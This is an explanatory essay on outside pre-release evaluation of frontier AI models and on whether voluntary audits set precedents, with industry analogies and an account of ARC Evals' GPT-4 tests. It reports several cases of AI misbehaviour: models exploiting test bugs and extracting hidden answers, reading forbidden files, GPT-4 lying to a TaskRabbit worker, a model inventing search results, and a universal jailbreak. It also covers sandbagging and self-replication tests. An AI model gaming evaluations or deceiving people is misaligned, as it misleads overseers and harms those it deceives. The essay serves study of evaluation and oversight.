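# Inviting outside auditors into frontier AI releases, and whether it sets a precedent

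## What outside evaluation before release involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a launch, the company's own staff test whether the new model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the wishes of the people running it. Since 2022 some of these companies have also let outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer, test the model or read the company's evidence about it before release. This is usually called pre-release testing or pre-deployment evaluation. Most of it has been voluntary. The company picks the evaluator, settles what the evaluator may see and for how long, and normally decides whether to release the model.

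### The evaluators and who pays them

Six organisations come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that called itself ARC Evals until December 2023. It studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, meaning a model that hides its aims or deceives the people overseeing it.
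- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, writes tests of what models know about dangerous biology.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds AI tools that probe the behaviour and inner workings of other models.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI *Safety* Institute until February 2025) is a government body that tests for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, and for weak safeguards.
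- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

Taxpayers fund the two institutes. Apollo, SecureBio and Transluce all started with charitable funding. METR lists foundations and individual donors, AISI among them, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has taken no funding from the companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. METR is not short of money at the moment; in August 2026 its *Updates* recorded about $71 million in new commitments over six months. AI companies therefore don't control METR's payroll, but they do control access to unreleased models, which METR needs for pre-release testing.

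### From training to launch

A company first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to be a useful assistant. Along the way it saves versions called checkpoints or snapshots. It may also have a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains. (A system card is a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards.) Anthropic gave most of the experts probing that model for weapons knowledge an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can seem to know less than it does.

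When outside evaluators test a model during training, the developer can still change the training in response. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after the institute began work, describes testing at intervals across a model's life as the more sophisticated approach. But the checkpoint evaluators test is not the model the public gets, and they largely have to trust the developer that the two are alike.

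The developer's own staff then use the model before anyone outside can, and this internal use can carry its own risks. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, capable enough at hacking that its own rules required safeguards inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests (tests of whether a model keeps to the limits its operators set) that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use Astra more widely as a coding agent. An outside evaluator involved at that point could still influence how closely the company monitors the model and which systems it can access, but one who arrives shortly before the public launch is too late to do so. METR argued in a January 2025 article that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-release testing is therefore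 an inadequate way to manage the risk.

The main round of safety tests concentrates on the version the company intends to release. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and that is the usual pattern. How much an outsider can add depends heavily on the calendar. AISI sorts its own work into tiers:

| Kind of test | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
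| Tests with manual work and some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Full expert probing, sometimes with trials comparing people who have the model against people who don't | Several weeks |

A worrying result in a cheap tier is supposed to trigger the next tier up, which only works if there are weeks left before release. AISI did not have enough time to complete its tests of how easily others could monitor Astra during long tasks, and OpenAI reported that limitation in the system card. Retraining is expensive this late, but the company can still delay the release, restrict who gets the model, or strengthen the safeguards.

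Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop malicious users from misusing a capable model. Testing them differs from testing what the model can do, because the evaluator plays the attacker. In April 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that AISI could not properly test that final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

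After that, the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators' input "contributes" to its risk judgments and launch decisions, which is much less than a veto. The company publishes the system card with the model, and the outside results usually take up a small part of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on AISI's cyber and alignment tests, which together fill about five of its roughly 190 pages. After release, a new finding can lead to a patch, a correction or, at the extreme, a withdrawal. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose, and each of Anthropic's covers all its current models.

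### Testing, reviewing and auditing

"Third-party evaluation" covers several different jobs. The most familiar is hands-on testing, which can be messy. In a test published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, counted in the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model kept exploiting bugs in the test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the test can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend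 and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Some evaluations are only partly external. An outside group writes the test, and the company runs it on its own model. SecureBio's virology test works this way. Human virologists averaged 22% on it, while OpenAI reported 56% for Astra and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. Readers have to rely on each company to have run the test properly.

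Reviewing means reading the developer's own evidence and asking whether the conclusion follows. METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in March of that year. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sets out what to look for in such a review. Typical faults are using data selectively and treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence of its absence. A reviewer can find flaws in an argument that no amount of prompting the model would expose. The main weakness, which the Forum concedes, is that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, and a reviewer who never tests the system can't tell how they hold up under stress.

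An audit, in the strict sense, checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, such as whether it ran the tests its policy promised or kept the model's files as secure as it said. An auditor needs that standard and the right to see records the company might prefer not to share. For most of the period since 2022, both were missing. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards for outside assessment did not yet exist. AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Journalists and others have often taken METR for an auditor, and METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, writing that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

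### What an outsider gets to see

Black-box access allows auditors only to send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access allows them to inspect or change its internal workings. The difference is clearest with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills.

An evaluator with black-box access can test whether a model's score drops when it learns that a high score might block its release. Apollo tried this on GPT-5.5, and the model kept answering correctly, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but the model may have behaved well because it recognised the set-up as a test. Apollo could investigate this because OpenAI had also given it the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which companies often hide from ordinary users. Apollo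 found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the runs, and in none of the comparison runs.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving well because of that suspicion, and its written reasoning may not reveal whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. Auditors with white-box access can check this more directly by suppressing the internal activity that goes with "this is a test" and seeing whether the good behaviour persists. If it doesn't, the earlier pass is little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

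Real access falls between these extremes, so later proposals sort it into levels. It also covers more than the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. METR still said it could not settle whether continued training was making the models better behaved or only better at evading the company's monitoring. It considers that impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test, because the answer is deep inside the company's internal systems.

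### Independence and redaction

An evaluator's independence depends partly on money and partly on who chooses the tests, but control over publication matters most to readers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. By METR's account, both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. Yet OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said so in the post and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That candour counts in METR's favour, though it did not prevent a dispute over its independence in late 2026. It also doesn't change the fact that the arrangement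 worked because OpenAI chose not to use its right to block conclusions.

Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, usually at the company's request, raises a similar difficulty. There are good reasons to redact details that would help competitors or help an attacker get around the safeguards. But readers can't tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or something that would embarrass the company. Letting the reviewer read the full report partly solves this problem. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted *Sabotage Risk Report*, so METR could judge the argument with the redacted material included.

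### Why a company agrees, and why it might refuse

The most practical reason for a company to invite outside evaluators is their expertise. AI companies employ few virologists, and a government institute can draw on classified knowledge of real threats that no company has. An outside opinion also makes a company's own assessment more credible. When Anthropic rated the risk of Mythos 5.1 automating AI research as low, it added in the summary of its system card that METR's test findings were consistent with that view.

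Another reason to invite outside evaluators is to influence future rules. OpenAI says it wants its recommendations on outside testing to inform emerging national and international standards. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes technical sense, since a model tested with poor tools will look weaker than it is, but it is also convenient for OpenAI if Codex becomes part of the standard method. More recently, legal compliance has become a reason too. Anthropic now engages outside evaluators under a framework it wrote to comply with California and EU rules.

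Delay is the obvious reason to refuse outside evaluation. AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, and a rival may launch in the meantime. Leaks are also a realistic worry. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later systematically probed its publicly reachable systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. Researchers working on an unreleased model also refer to it only by a codename.

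Bad publicity may weigh more than either, because it can follow even from a test that goes as planned. METR reported in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Anthropic had to report in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that an outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. A company that wants to avoid that risk has seldom needed to refuse outright. The Frontier Model Forum says developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developers judge which times and depths those are.

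## Why one company's invitation might become common practice

A company that lets outsiders test its model this year doesn't have to do so again next year, and its competitors don't have to do it at all. The invitation can set a precedent only as a custom does, by changing what other people do, expect or require. Before the first outside tests of GPT-4 in 2022, researchers had reasons both to think outside testing could spread this way and to doubt it. Much of the hard evidence comes from other industries.

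### The case before GPT-4

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that outsiders can't check what an AI developer says about its own safety work. Developers have fair reasons not to publish everything, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing misuse of the system, but they can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor with confidential access can check the developer's claims against the private material and publicly report whether they are accurate, as auditors already do in finance and air travel.

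The report, which had 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI, also considered how a developer could verify that its rivals would follow best practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". A company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to rush. But rivals who share commercial plans directly risk breaking competition law, and *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) pointed out that third-party auditing avoids several of these legal concerns.

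Brundage and colleagues could not say how to get auditing started. It costs money, there were no established methods for auditing AI systems, and someone had to start what they called a "self-sustaining process" in which the practice could mature and grow. They recommended a task force to study the question, and they wanted private auditing to complement government regulation, not replace it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes across American industries, from nursing homes to children's toys, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone to account. Much depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and what happens after the audit.

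The arguments in both works, together with some older economics, suggest several ways one invitation could lead to another, though neither work sets out a theory of precedent.

### What an invitation leaves behind

The simplest reason is that one company can prove it is possible. Until someone has tried it, a company can plausibly object that giving outsiders access to an unreleased model would leak secrets or disrupt the launch schedule. Once a competitor has done it without either happening, the objection is much weaker, but only for the kind of access the competitor gave. If auditors only spent a week sending prompts to a model, companies still wouldn't know whether they could safely open their training records.

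An invitation also produces contracts and methods that others can reuse. The first company pays lawyers to draft confidentiality terms and engineers to set up secure access, and the next one could save much of that expense. Brundage and colleagues expected the same auditing process to work across laboratories and countries, including countries that regulate AI differently. But secrecy has made these arrangements hard to copy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that developers who share non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts, with terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator who works for several companies can still use what it learned at one when working for another, but a rival or a lawmaker without such an evaluator has little information to work from.

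An early invitation also helps evaluators gain experience. People learn to test unreleased models mostly by testing them, so without invitations there are few experienced evaluators, and a company can reasonably doubt that inviting one is worth the trouble. An auditor who stays with a single company learns a lot about it but may become less strict. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. It is probably better for the practice if evaluators gain experience at several companies than if they stay with one.

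Finally, a company that announces outside testing gives its staff and lawmakers a promise to cite. Brundage and colleagues valued published codes of conduct for a similar reason. Although the codes are vague, they set out criteria the developer has accepted as fair. An employee who objects to skipping the tests can argue that the company should do what it did last time, without having to show that outside testing is a good idea. A lawmaker who is told that a testing requirement is unworkable can cite the company's own press release in response.

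However, the more firmly a company expects its first invitation to bind it to later ones, the more reason it has not to issue any. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, lists reasons why sellers with good results keep quiet about them. One is the fear that publishing a good result now will oblige the seller to publish a worse one later.

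### What a rival's silence suggests

The mechanism with the most theory behind it involves the companies that don't invite outside auditors. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller can't profit from hiding bad news.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a "persuasion game" between an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, and a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that he withholds only very unfavourable facts. If the buyer assumes this, the salesman does best to reveal everything.

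With several sellers, the result is a chain reaction that economists call unravelling. Suppose three AI companies have safety worth 90, 60 and 30 to customers and governments, who can't see those numbers. Outsiders value each silent company at the average of all the silent ones, so while all three stay silent, they value each at 60.

Now suppose opening up is free. The safest company invites testers because they will confirm that it is worth 90, a gain of 30. The two silent companies are then worth 45 on average. The middle company is worth 60, so it opens up too. That leaves the least safe company as the only silent one, and everyone can work out that it is worth 30.

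Suppose instead that opening up costs 20, counting staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. The safest company still opens up, because it nets 70 (90 minus 20), compared with 60 if it stays silent. The middle company would net only 40 by opening up, compared with 45 for silence, so it stays silent and the chain stops after one company. The least safe company benefits, because outsiders value it at 45 when it is worth 30. The middle company is undervalued by 15, but proving its worth would cost 20.

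According to Dranove and Jin, several economists have found in general models that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. Dranove and Jin think this fits hospitals, since highly ranked ones often advertise their ratings and average ones don't.

The example also shows why contracts and trained evaluators matter. The middle company would invite auditors if the cost fell below 15, so an early invitation that made the next one cheaper could restart the chain, even if no company cared more about safety than before. At a cost above 30, even the safest company would not invite auditors.

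### Where the theory fits AI badly

The theory depends on outsiders being able to check the evidence. Milgrom's salesman can't misreport his data, perhaps because he has to demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising. An AI company is much less constrained. It may give evaluators a checkpoint that differs from the released model, or run an outside group's test itself and report the score. Even a capable evaluator acting in good faith may fail to get a firm number, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a careful company and a careless one can both obtain a reassuring report, inviting evaluators no longer distinguishes them, and the careful company loses its main reason to go first.

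Outsiders also have to notice when a company stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Dranove and Jin review models in which sellers fail to disclose because buyers don't pay attention, don't understand what they read, or think too well of sellers who disclose nothing. They note that restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators forced them to publish. Suppose outsiders in the example above keep valuing every silent company at 60, whatever its rivals do. The middle company then gains nothing by opening up, even if doing so is free.

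I suspect this is the weaker point for the general public and the stronger one for specialists.

Most people who use a chatbot never ask who tested it, but a few journalists, corporate customers and officials do keep track, and their attention might be enough to make outside audits common practice. Even they can miss cases where a company invites an evaluator, dislikes the result and publishes nothing, because from outside it looks just like a company that never invited anyone.

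Other assumptions on Dranove and Jin's list also fit AI poorly. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products, but a developer that never tested for some danger can truthfully say it knows of none. Worse, sellers who expect to have to disclose what they find may choose to find out less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. Another assumption is that quality runs along a single scale. A frontier model may be well protected against misuse in biology but poorly protected against misuse in hacking, and its developer can invite outsiders to examine only the biology protections.

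Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful, all avoided talking about long-term harm because the subject put people off smoking altogether. AI companies may be similarly reluctant to disclose a danger that all their models share.

### When the first arrangement is weak

If the practice does spread, it may spread in a poor form. When a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the company auditing itself, as Raji and colleagues put it.

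HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled all public communication about it through its own publicity channels. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. Pymetrics, which also sells AI hiring tools, took part in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit" and helped to frame the questions. Companies can use even a sound method as advertising. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed 100% accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action in several places over how it had collected its images of faces.

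A weak arrangement is a dangerous precedent because it is cheap. If customers and officials give a shallow test as much credit as a deep one, the next company has little reason to pay for the deep one. Lawmakers can then write the low standard into law. Raji and colleagues pointed out that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, counted auditors as "independent" even though the audited company would choose and pay them. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still warning that AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

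One argument for inviting auditors is that a practice has to begin somewhere and can improve with use. Older industries offer some support for this. In the schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, third-party auditors always had some privileged access to information, and they also needed accreditation wherever the audited business chose and paid them. But a public agency ran or oversaw most of these schemes, so they are poor evidence that companies will raise auditing standards on their own.

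### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Responsible Care is a good test of what a voluntary standard can do without outside checks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US industry's main trade body, created it in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

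Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for this by the time of the main study.

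In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the programme's members with the rest of the industry. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and checked whether each facility polluted more or less than its size and line of business would predict. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because these firms were large, they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

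Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. This is nearly the reverse of unravelling, in which the best performers step forward first. It makes sense if membership demands little and every member gets the same badge, because the companies with the worst records then gain the most from joining.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were rightly cautious about this result, because the difference lost its statistical significance when they added controls for fixed differences between individual firms or facilities. That test is hard to pass, since it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. No version of the analysis showed a benefit from membership.

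More encouragingly, toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, staying out did bring pressure, much as the theory of silence would predict, but joining was enough to escape it. We can't tell from the data whether this happened.

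An industry spokesman quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) responded that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme that included third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He also cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care. So a weak precedent can get stronger, though in this case it took years and unfavourable research findings.

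### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Bringing in outsiders doesn't help much if they have reason to please the company. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where a court began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits in 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

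Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
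- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

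Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, an important air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit. When the researchers had the same plants measured again, 59% of readings were over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the rules.

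Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the change didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

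Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without rechecks, for example, would leave an auditor free to take the money and still write a report that suits the plant.

The finding about independence probably applies to AI better than the finding about pollution. METR's funding removes one of Gujarat's problems, but an evaluator who wants to see the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Later proposals to assign evaluators to AI companies address that incentive. Gujarat also had numerical limits, instruments that a second team could use to repeat a reading, and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Outside testing of AI models began without agreed limits or a regulator to enforce them.

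Some auditors in the old system did honest work, and a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that plants using them received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that these auditors stayed in business by lending their good name to selected clients, although they call the evidence only broadly consistent with that. An AI company could likewise use a respected evaluator's name to discourage harder questions, even if the evaluator's report is accurate.

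### How to recognise a working precedent

A press release about outside testing is weak evidence that anything has changed. Five signs would be stronger:

- The company repeats it. One invitation may come down to a single enthusiastic manager or a quiet month. Inviting evaluators again when a rival is about to launch, or after they published something embarrassing last time, is much more convincing.
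- Rivals copy it. Two companies may simply be reacting to the same public pressure, so timing alone doesn't show that one followed the other. Shared contract terms or methods, or a rival's own statement that it is following an example, would be better evidence.
- The terms deepen. Evaluators get more time, see more and publish more freely. Counting participants can mislead here, because Responsible Care gained members for years without any sign that membership made them cleaner.
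- Stopping carries a cost. Customers leave, staff object or officials ask questions when a company drops the practice. Somebody has to notice first, which is easier if the company has said in public what it will do and when.
- A rule adopts it. In 2012 the Gujarat regulator formally approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its pollution auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. The changes took effect in January 2015, and the new guidelines, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* records, made random assignment a requirement.

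## OpenAI and Anthropic invite ARC Evals, 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. That month it began recruiting outsiders to look for flaws. More than 50 experts took part, in fields from chemistry to law, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. They included a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on how to keep advanced AI under human control. The team became known as ARC Evals and later as METR.

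Beth Barnes led ARC Evals. She had left OpenAI that summer and was working with the researcher Paul Christiano on what a responsible AI company should do. In the podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), she said that OpenAI contacted ARC through its general testing programme and that Anthropic similarly gave the team early access to Claude. Nothing she said suggests that either company was copying the other.

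Barnes wasn't a complete outsider. She left OpenAI with shares in the company, pledged 80% of them to charity and sold the last in 2023. She had also signed a leaving agreement that barred her from disparaging OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism and had more or less forgotten about it. Her team's confidentiality terms covered anything she learned from the tests anyway.

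### Could the model survive on its own?

ARC wanted to know whether people could get a model to "autonomously replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, in the wild", as Barnes put it in an early 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. The team's full report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), later specified that the model would have to make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. ARC did not require the model to break out of the company's servers first, because someone might steal or leak its files.

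Barnes argued that many catastrophic scenarios involve this stage, since a model that has spread copies of itself across the internet is hard to shut down. She also expected models to reach this stage before they could do anything more advanced, such as rapidly improve themselves. But she acknowledged that the test would miss other dangers. A model that can't operate well on its own might still help someone build a biological weapon.

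She also wanted to turn the tests into rules. Her plan was to write good standards before lawmakers became heavily involved, "have some friendly labs sign up to them", and then ask governments to make them mandatory. The voluntary agreements would thus serve as a precedent for regulation. She thought companies would agree more readily if they trusted the auditors more and the measurements were better. Her own tests were still expensive and subjective, and she worried that an auditor's opinion of a company could bias the result.

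### How the tests worked

A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a program to turn GPT-4's text into actions. The program gave the model a goal and a list of commands. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a command, which the program ran on a cloud server, adding the result to the model's next prompt. The model could hand part of the job to a new copy of itself. ARC gave the model a small amount of money and an account with a language model service to see whether it could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

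ARC mostly tested pieces of the problem separately. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

In her talk, Barnes showed how such a test could fail, using an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. ARC asked it to modify the program it was running in. One copy of the model searched the program's files for the relevant code and got an empty result. It then reported matches anyway and sent an invented summary to the copy that had given it the job.

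Humans helped a good deal in these early tests. ARC had no tool that let the model browse the web, so a person did the browsing. Staff sometimes chose the most promising of several outputs or corrected mistakes such as invented facts. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023, Barnes explained that some of this help was a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), which OpenAI had not let ARC do. If the model still failed after a person had fixed its smaller errors, it was probably a long way from succeeding. This builds in a sensible safety margin, but a success may depend heavily on the person's help.

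### The hired worker and the CAPTCHA

In the best-known episode from the tests, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI published a short excerpt in the system card. A headline such as Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* could easily leave the impression that the model had thought of the scheme itself.

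According to the longer transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out each click and keystroke the model specified, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

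The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, the site showed another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed giving it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for help and sent a screenshot.

The worker solved that puzzle, but the site presented another, and the worker asked whether they were talking to a robot. The model then reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and made up the excuse about its eyesight. No human wrote either line, though the false name in the prompt had already nudged the model towards deception. The worker sent back an answer, but the CAPTCHA had timed out, plausibly because relaying everything through a person was so slow, and the researcher stopped there. OpenAI's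 excerpt ends with the worker providing the results, so its readers couldn't know that the login had failed.

The episode is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could tell a stranger a convincing lie in pursuit of a goal, but poor evidence that it could have organised any of this alone. ARC stopped helping agents that got stuck. In the tests for its full report, staff overrode the model's refusals, worked around faults in their own tools and checked actions that would affect the outside world. That report's phishing test targeted a student who, unlike the TaskRabbit worker, had agreed to take part.

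Barnes accepted that tests like these could become dangerous with more capable models. She said in June 2023 that ARC Evals was setting up a safety oversight board, which her team would have to persuade before running its experiments.

### Testing the wrong version

ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. But ARC did not have access to the final version before OpenAI released it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the final version could take in more text at once and solve some problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. It added that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge what the released model could do.

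Kinniment and colleagues later measured some of the difference. They ran four agents, each a model combined with a control program, once on each of 12 tasks. The agent built on the pre-release GPT-4 completed one task, finding a password in a set of files. The agent built on the released GPT-4, with nearly the same program, completed that task and three others, which were making a phone call, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 completed two tasks.

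All of the agents failed the hard tasks. In the phishing test, the agent using the released GPT-4 researched a different person with the target's name and built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. Then it got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting.

ARC's conclusion therefore also held for the released version. The comparison is rough, because the agents attempted each task only once and the released model could handle more text, which may explain part of its lead. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's extra training, meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, may also have made it better at these tasks. Any such improvement mattered little for GPT-4, which was far from the threshold for danger. But if a model were close to that threshold, the released version could fail an evaluation that an early checkpoint had passed.

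The public's use of GPT-4 after its launch gave some further reassurance. ARC had forecast how often people would get the model to do things ARC had thought it couldn't, and Barnes told Filan that the result was at the low end of what the team expected. The effect of fine-tuning was still unknown, but Kinniment and colleagues expected that it could produce substantially more competent agents. They also warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be dangerous.

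### What the public learned

At launch, the public got about two pages on ARC's evaluation in the GPT-4 system card. They contained five sample tasks, the CAPTCHA excerpt, the conclusion and an honest account of the access ARC lacked. ARC published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023) three days after the release. A table of results and full transcripts came out later that year, after GPT-4 had been on sale for months.

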